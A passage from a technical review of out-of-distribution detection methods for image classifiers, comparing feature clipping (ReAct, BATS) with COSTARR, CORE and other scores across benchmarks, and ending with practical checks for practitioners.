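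The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a known object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. The hypothesis further predicts that the largest logit should work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which does not weight features separately for each class. It did in all five of their tests, including CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 88.3% against 59.7%. But this is not a general rule, since KNN and ViM did much better than logit-based scores on Textures. Dietterich and Guyer tested new kinds of object, for which missing familiar features are probably a better signal than they are for surface patterns.

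The hypothesis and ReAct's explanation that OOD images have unusually large features can both be true if an OOD image activates fewer features but a few of them very strongly. Guglielmo and Masana found this pattern on ResNet-50. Clipping the large features then makes the score depend more on how many familiar features are active. In this view, clipping improves the detector, which still detects familiarity rather than novelty.

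A familiarity detector can also miss an unfamiliar object when a familiar one is present, and clipping cannot fix this. If a picture shows a dog next to an unknown animal, the dog supplies all the familiar features and the picture gets a high familiarity score.

### Adding a score for what is new

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to measure the new features directly. They use B-cos networks, whose whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear map that shows which parts of the image contributed to the output. Their novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this map and the image, so it is high when the network's output leaves much of the image unexplained. They add it to an ordinary familiarity score, the distance to the two nearest training images.

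In anomaly detection tests, where each network learned a single normal class, the combined score raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves and from 0.87 to 0.96 for birds against kangaroos. It made no difference for three of the ten classes.

The method's reported average gain over the next best method is more than 2.5% across eight benchmarks, but the individual results in the paper's table give a difference of only 0.7 points. Adding the novelty score reportedly reduces errors by about 40%, but that figure uses the best threshold for each class, chosen with the test labels. The method also requires a special kind of network, so unlike BATS, it cannot be added to an existing classifier.

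In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) look for the missing information in the final layer. Their attenuation hypothesis is that small weights, which help separate the known classes, also suppress features that could reveal an unknown input. If a feature's weight for the predicted class is near zero, even a very unusual value barely changes that class's logit.

COSTARR works as follows:

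1. Find the class m with the largest logit.
2. Multiply each feature by its weight for class m, and join the resulting list to the list of original features.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this joint list and its average over correctly classified training images of class m, and rescale it to between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the result by the largest logit, which is also rescaled to between 0 and 1.

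Suppose the average features of a class are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4, and its weights are 2, 1 and 0. An unfamiliar image with the features 1.5, 1.2 and 4.0 has the same logit for this class, 4.2, as an image with the average features. If this is still its largest logit, the class contributes the same amount to the energy score for both images, but COSTARR's similarity falls from 1 to 0.88. If BATS had first clipped the 4.0 to 1.625, the similarity would be 0.98, so clipping would remove most of the signal that COSTARR uses.

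Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five networks trained on ImageNet. The AUROC values for two of them, ResNet-50 and the more recent vision transformer Hiera-H, were:

| Network and OOD data | Largest logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 80.4% | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, NINCO | 72.9% | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50, Textures | 71.4% | 85.2% | 90.5% |
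| Hiera-H, iNaturalist | 88.3% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Hiera-H, NINCO | 78.6% | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Hiera-H, Textures | 86.0% | 93.0% | 94.7% |

PostMax, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. Unlike COSTARR, it helps only if unknown inputs have longer feature vectors than known ones, which is true of only some networks.

The evidence for the attenuation hypothesis is mixed. The hypothesis is that a detector needs both the original and the weighted features, but the original features did nearly as well alone. On a measure that also requires the correct label for ID images, the original features scored 0.746 on iNaturalist with ResNet-50, compared with 0.773 for full COSTARR. With Hiera-H, the scores were 0.854 and 0.856. The main benefit seems to come from comparing an image's features with the average for its predicted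 class.

The comparison with SCALE also needs care. On ResNet-50, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured AUROC values between 60.4% and 75.6% for SCALE, while Guglielmo and Masana measured an average of 90.42% on their ImageNet test. A difference that large suggests the two ResNet-50s were trained differently, or that SCALE was poorly tuned in one of the tests.

### Images altered to look familiar

If a detector relies on familiar features, an attacker can try to add them to an unfamiliar image. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) made small, calculated changes to images. They could easily raise the familiarity scores of unfamiliar images, but lowering the scores of familiar ones was harder.

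Raising every image's score did little harm to detection, because familiar images' scores rose too and the ranking stayed mostly the same. But raising only the new images' scores and lowering only the familiar images' scores could reverse the ranking almost completely. These results come from one small network and one dataset, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### Remedies and their costs

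One remedy is to train the classifier on OOD examples, as in outlier exposure, where the network learns to give all classes equal probability on a set of outlier images. When Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier images. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, and the drop was more than 10% on images of known classes that had been photographed or processed differently. Outlier exposure may therefore do more harm than good in a system that must keep working in bad weather or with a new camera.

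Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Richer features are a more general remedy. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, training on extra classes should help, because the network then learns features that describe objects in more detail. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with ten known classes from CIFAR-100 and ten new ones. Adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. This also addresses part of Garrepalli's concern about large numbers of classes, since a network can be trained on many classes while the score treats only some of them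 as familiar. However, this approach requires extra labeled data.

Large-scale pretraining has a similar effect. In Li and colleagues' tests, the FPR95 of the largest logit on ImageNet-OOD fell from 80.4% with ResNet-50 to 44.8% with the pretrained ViT-G/14, which still accepted nearly half of the OOD images. Pretraining can also make a benchmark too easy. Some of the best networks in their study had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the images in ImageNet-OOD, so they had already seen the "new" classes. On the harder set that Rozumnyi and colleagues built, even the large pretrained EVA02-L did badly.

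A detector can also combine several layers, since unfamiliar inputs may produce unusual features in early layers but not in the last one. *COMBOOD*, which uses the extreme values at each activation layer as well as distances between features, has a published AUROC of 97.0% on Textures with ResNet-50, compared with 90.5% for COSTARR. But it scores lower than COSTARR on iNaturalist (87.1% against 93.1%) and OpenImage-O (86.6% against 91.0%). This fits the idea that early layers help more with unusual surface patterns than with unfamiliar objects. The drawback is that the detector has to store statistics for many layers and compare each image with training data.

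The best layer also depends on the kind of novelty. Sivaprasad and Fritz computed their novelty score at the input for small defects, at a middle layer for very different images and near the output for similar classes. Someone who doesn't know which kind to expect would have to combine these scores, and combining scores doesn't always improve detection. When Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability, detection improved for some networks on Textures but not clearly on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

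## Do the gains hold on other models, data and tasks?

Later tests confirm only some of the gains. On networks trained on ImageNet, clipping usually still improves the energy score, though often by less than the original papers reported. On networks trained on smaller images or pathology slides, ReAct often made detection worse. Few later comparisons include BATS.

### The disagreement over BATS and ReAct

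Zhu and colleagues reported that BATS had a lower average FPR95 than ReAct on MobileNet-V2. When Gao and colleagues ran both methods for the TSRE paper, ReAct came out ahead:

| OOD data | Energy, BATS paper | Energy, TSRE paper | ReAct, BATS paper | ReAct, TSRE paper | BATS, BATS paper | BATS, TSRE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 49.52% | 59.50% | 37.08% | 45.27% | 31.56% | 50.63% |
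| SUN | 63.06% | 62.65% | 53.13% | 53.29% | 41.68% | 57.36% |
| Places | 69.24% | 69.37% | 54.15% | 61.04% | 52.43% | 64.46% |
| Textures | 58.16% | 58.05% | 42.45% | 41.13% | 38.69% | 40.00% |
| Average | 60.00% | 62.39% | 46.70% | 50.18% | 41.09% | 53.11% |

BATS still improves on plain energy in the later test, but by 9 points instead of 19. The BATS results in the two papers are nearly the same on Textures but differ by 12 to 19 points on the other three datasets.

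In the TSRE paper, ReAct also beat BATS with other scores, by 0.8 points with the maximum softmax probability and 2.7 points with ODIN. In the BATS paper, BATS led by 11 and 9 points with those scores. On other networks, Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on ResNet-18, and BATS was about 2.5 points ahead on both ResNet-50 and a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

Several differences between the experiments could be responsible:

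- **Lambda:** Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.4 for MobileNet-V2, a very narrow range. The main text of the TSRE paper gives no λ for BATS, and a wider range would clip much less.
- **Weights:** Both teams used networks already trained on ImageNet, but there is more than one published set of weights for MobileNet-V2.
- **Softplus:** Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with this smooth function in their ImageNet experiments. The TSRE paper doesn't mention doing so.
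- **Place of the clip:** The TSRE paper describes BATS as clipping the features that leave the feature extractor, using the mean and standard deviation of those features in training. That is closer to TFEM, the variant that did much worse than BATS on ResNet-50.

Plain energy has no settings, so its results show how similar the two tests were before clipping. They agree to within half a point on SUN, Places and Textures but differ by 10 points on iNaturalist, so something about the iNaturalist test was different. That difference can't explain the gap for BATS on SUN and Places, which appears only after clipping.

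The figure of 53.11% also appears in Yuan and colleagues' earlier DDCS paper, but the two teams overlap, so this is probably a single measurement. ReAct also did worse in the TSRE paper than in its own, where Sun and colleagues reported 45.0% on MobileNet-V2 and the same result for plain energy as in the TSRE paper. Papers that propose a new method may understate older methods when they rerun them, because the team has less reason to tune them carefully. It will be unclear whether BATS or ReAct is better on this network until someone tests both with the same weights and equally careful tuning.

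### How each paper chose its settings

Tuning on the test data would make a method look better than it is. ReAct, VRA and DAVIS were tuned on noise or noisy ID images instead, but LINe's reported settings are the ones that did best on the test sets, and the same may be true of DDCS and TSRE.

For BATS, Zhu and colleagues compared values of λ on the four OOD test sets. A very small λ damaged detection on ImageNet, while a very large one gave the same result as plain energy. They could have used the test sets to pick their values, though the comparison doesn't show that they did.

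Using only ID data avoids the problem, but researchers can then measure only how many values a ceiling would clip, not whether clipping them will separate ID from OOD images. A rule such as "clip the top 10%" may therefore improve detection on one network and worsen it on another.

### A systematic comparison

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this kind of rule on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, and a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones. They used three training methods, each of which also trains the network to estimate its own confidence. They added ReAct and ASH-S to nine scores computed from the logits or class probabilities, and set ReAct's ceiling at the 90th percentile of the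 features on ID validation images.

Their main metric is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. The detector accepts test inputs one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. Each step gives the share of all test inputs that the detector has accepted so far but should have rejected. AUGRC is the average of this share across the steps, so lower is better.

The OOD tests leave out ID images that the classifier labels wrongly, so the only inputs to reject are the OOD images. If they make up a share p of the test inputs, then

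AUGRC = p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC) + p²/2

With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, AUGRC is 0.125 for a perfect ranking, 0.25 for a random one and 0.375 for a completely reversed one. An increase of 0.001 then corresponds to a loss of 0.4 AUROC points.

The next table shows the average change in AUGRC, in thousandths, for four of the nine scores. Positive numbers mean worse detection. The percentages in parentheses are the share of tests in which the method improved the score. Each test pairs one network with one OOD dataset.

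| Score | ReAct on VGG-13 | ReAct on ResNet-18 | ASH-S on VGG-13 | ASH-S on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +4.71 (24%) | +13.16 (20%) | +0.02 (56%) | +0.02 (59%) |
| Largest logit | +4.34 (30%) | +13.18 (21%) | +0.03 (59%) | −0.01 (65%) |
| Energy | +6.45 (33%) | +8.95 (21%) | +0.04 (61%) | −0.03 (69%) |
| GradNorm | +43.39 (21%) | +84.10 (1%) | +0.08 (54%) | +1.10 (44%) |

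ReAct made all nine scores worse on average with both networks. It would lower the AUROC of energy on VGG-13 by 2.6 points if ID and OOD images were equally common. ASH-S made almost no difference, except for a small loss with GradNorm on ResNet-18.

ReAct did help in some settings. On VGG-13, it did the most harm with Tiny ImageNet as the ID data, where the average change over the nine scores was +29.1. With the 20-class version of CIFAR-100, the average change was +1.4 and the median was slightly below zero, so ReAct helped about as often as it hurt. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also identified the detectors that were statistically tied for best in each of 36 combinations of training method, ID data and type of OOD data. In eight combinations, all with CIFAR-100 or its 20-class version, some scores were in the best group with ReAct but not without it.

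The poor average may partly reflect where Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied ReAct. They clipped values before the last max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, whereas Sun and colleagues clipped the final feature vector. Suppose the ceiling clips 10% of the values before pooling. If each window has four independent values, 34% of the pooled values will have been clipped (1 − 0.9⁴). Neighboring values are usually correlated, so the real share is probably lower, but still likely well above 10%. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, clipping 35% of the features made detection much worse than not clipping.

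### Can a user predict which detector will work?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best kind of detector depends on the network and on how different the OOD data are from the ID data. On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit worked best on near-OOD data, while detectors based on the geometry of the features did better on more distant data. On vision transformers, the best detectors mostly measured how badly a simple model of the ID features reconstructs an input's features.

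They tried to predict the best detectors from neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to gather tightly around their average as training goes on. Their predictor measures neural collapse on the training data and shortlists detectors, so it needs no OOD data for the new network. They fitted it on the VGG-13 networks and tested it on the ResNet-18s, where it shortlisted about eight of 22 detectors. They then measured how far the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist reduced this shortfall by 55% on near-OOD data and 80% on far-OOD data.

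On the more distant kinds of network, 47 ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor's shortlist was only about as good as a random one of the same length. The 22 detectors also did not include the versions with ReAct or ASH-S, so users can't use the predictor to decide whether to clip.

### Transformers

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, compared 16 existing detectors with their own on five networks, including two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. The average AUROC values were:

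| Network and ID data | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 81.8% | 36.8% | 71.0% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 86.7% | 53.4% | 85.0% | 90.7% |

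ASH was close to chance on Swin-B and well below it on ViT-B/16. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ASH's assumption that most features are near zero, which does not hold for transformers.

ReAct outperformed the energy score on all three ImageNet networks. Extreme values in OOD images don't easily explain the gain on ViT-B/16. Yang and colleagues plotted the features and found that OOD images had isolated spikes above ReAct's ceiling on a convolutional network, but the features of ID and OOD images looked much alike on the transformer.

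On ResNet-50, most of ReAct's gain came from the four datasets on which Sun and colleagues originally tested it. The average gains in AUROC over energy, calculated from the published results for each dataset, were:

| Network | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | SSB-hard, NINCO, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.9 points | 1.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
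| Swin-B | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |

The largest gain on ResNet-50, 9.5 points, was on Places, where many images contain ImageNet objects. The original benchmark therefore overstates how well ReAct works on this network. The same may be true of BATS, which Zhu and colleagues tested mainly on the same four datasets, but Yang and colleagues did not test BATS.

ReAct sometimes made detection much worse when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. On the WideResNet, it lowered AUROC from 78.7% to 70.0% on CIFAR-10 (near-OOD) and from 76.8% to 55.7% on MNIST's handwritten digits (far-OOD). It raised AUROC on Textures from 76.3% to 83.3%, so there were large changes in both directions that the average doesn't show.

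### CORE: using what the classifier ignores

CORE leaves the features unchanged and adds a second score to the energy score. It splits the feature vector into two parts. One lies along the predicted class's weights and determines that class's logit. The other, called the residual, is at right angles to those weights and has no effect on that logit.

Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of ID images in the same class tend to point in a similar direction, while those of OOD images match this direction less well. CORE estimates each class's average direction from training images and computes the cosine similarity between this direction and a new image's residual. It then puts the similarity and the energy score on a common scale and adds them.

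Suppose the predicted class has weights (2, 1, 0) and a typical ID image has features (1.5, 1.2, 0.4). The logit is 4.2. The part of the features along the weights is (1.68, 0.84, 0), which leaves a residual of (−0.18, 0.36, 0.4). Changing the third feature to 4.0 leaves the logit at 4.2, but the residual becomes (−0.18, 0.36, 4.0). If the typical image's residual points in the class's average direction, the similarity between the residual and that direction falls from 1 to 0.77. Clipping the 4.0 to 1.625 first would raise the similarity to 0.85 and so remove some of the evidence that CORE uses.

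CORE had the highest average AUROC over the five networks, 84.9%, compared with 83.6% for the next best method. But ReAct had a lower FPR95 than CORE on ResNet-50 (49.9% against 51.2%) and ViT-B/16 (57.7% against 61.8%). On the CIFAR-100 networks, COMBOOD's AUROC was 4 to 6 points higher than CORE's. About 13 training images per class were enough for CORE on ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail in different cases because the two parts of the feature vector are at right angles. The right angle alone does not ensure this, since the parts can still vary together from image to image. On ID images, the correlation between the scores was below 0.1 on three networks but 0.49 on the WideResNet. Yang and colleagues also tried replacing energy with the largest logit or the maximum softmax probability, but not with a score computed from clipped features, which would be worth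 testing given ReAct's FPR95.

### Pathology slides

In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 40 existing detectors on tissue scans. The classifier distinguished the two most common types of non-small cell lung cancer. The OOD slides showed cancers of other organs or used a different stain. Some were very hard to tell apart from the ID slides, because gland-forming cancers of the breast, colon and pancreas look much like one of the two lung cancers.

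The classifiers were ResNet-18s whose input was the output of a large pretrained pathology model. In one version, this model summarized the whole slide. In the other, it described small patches, and a further network combined them. The average AUROC over the six OOD datasets with detailed results was:

| Input to the classifier | Energy | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the whole slide | 79.6% | 73.8% |
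| Combined patches | 59.7% | 54.5% |

With whole-slide summaries, both ReAct and SCALE did worse than energy on all six datasets. With patches, ReAct did better than energy on both pancreatic cancer datasets and worse on the other four.

Kahya and colleagues' own method, ZIO, represents each known class by combining a text description with a single example slide. It scores a new slide by its similarity to the closest class. With whole-slide summaries, it averaged 97.8% AUROC on the same six datasets. ZIO has an advantage over the other detectors because only it uses the pretrained model's knowledge of medical terms.

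These results suggest that ReAct's gains on photographs may not carry over to medical images. They are weaker evidence about clipping in general, because a ResNet-18 with two classes and a preprocessed input is an unusual classifier. The 40 detectors did not include BATS, although ResNet-18 normally has the batch normalization layers that BATS needs.

### Object detectors and language models

The experiments on TSRE, BATS and DDCS used only image classifiers, so they don't show whether clipping to a typical range would help an object detector, a language model or a model that matches images with text. Gao and colleagues introduce the OOD problem with the example of a self-driving car whose object detector meets an unfamiliar object, but they didn't test TSRE on object detectors.

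Each of these systems would need its own version of the method:

- An object detector scores many regions in each image and labels most of them as background. An unfamiliar object can be missed because the detector treats it as background, and a lower score would not help in that case.
- A language model produces a new feature vector for every piece of text it processes. The user would have to decide which vectors to clip and how to combine their scores. Li and colleagues' test on pairs of sentences, where the maximum softmax probability did very badly, did not involve clipping.
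- A model that matches images with text usually scales each feature vector to length 1 before comparing them. Clipping one value before this step therefore changes all the others.

### Checks before relying on clipping

Published averages are a poor guide to how clipping will work on a new system, but a few checks can reveal most of the problems described above:

1. **Count the altered values for each class.** An average of 20% can hide a class that loses the one channel that identifies it. It also helps to compare how many images of each class the detector rejects with and without clipping. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a threshold that accepts 95% rejects 2.5 per class on average. A class that loses 15 needs a closer look.
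2. **Look for negative features.** If there are many, the lower end of a BATS range starts to matter, and ASH and SCALE may fail in their original forms. The check should use the exact point in the network where the method acts, since pooling and normalization change the values.
3. **Measure accuracy before and after.** A large drop suggests that the range is too narrow, even if the system uses the clipped features only for detection.
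4. **Fix the settings without the target OOD data.** Random noise or a separate set of OOD images can serve for tuning. Slightly different settings should give similar results, which was not the case for LINe.
5. **Test on near-OOD data.** One way is to train a copy of the classifier without a few of its classes and use those classes as OOD data. The images then come from the same source as the ID images, so the detector can't rely on differences in image quality. Results for each dataset should appear next to those for plain energy, because an average can hide a large loss on one of them.
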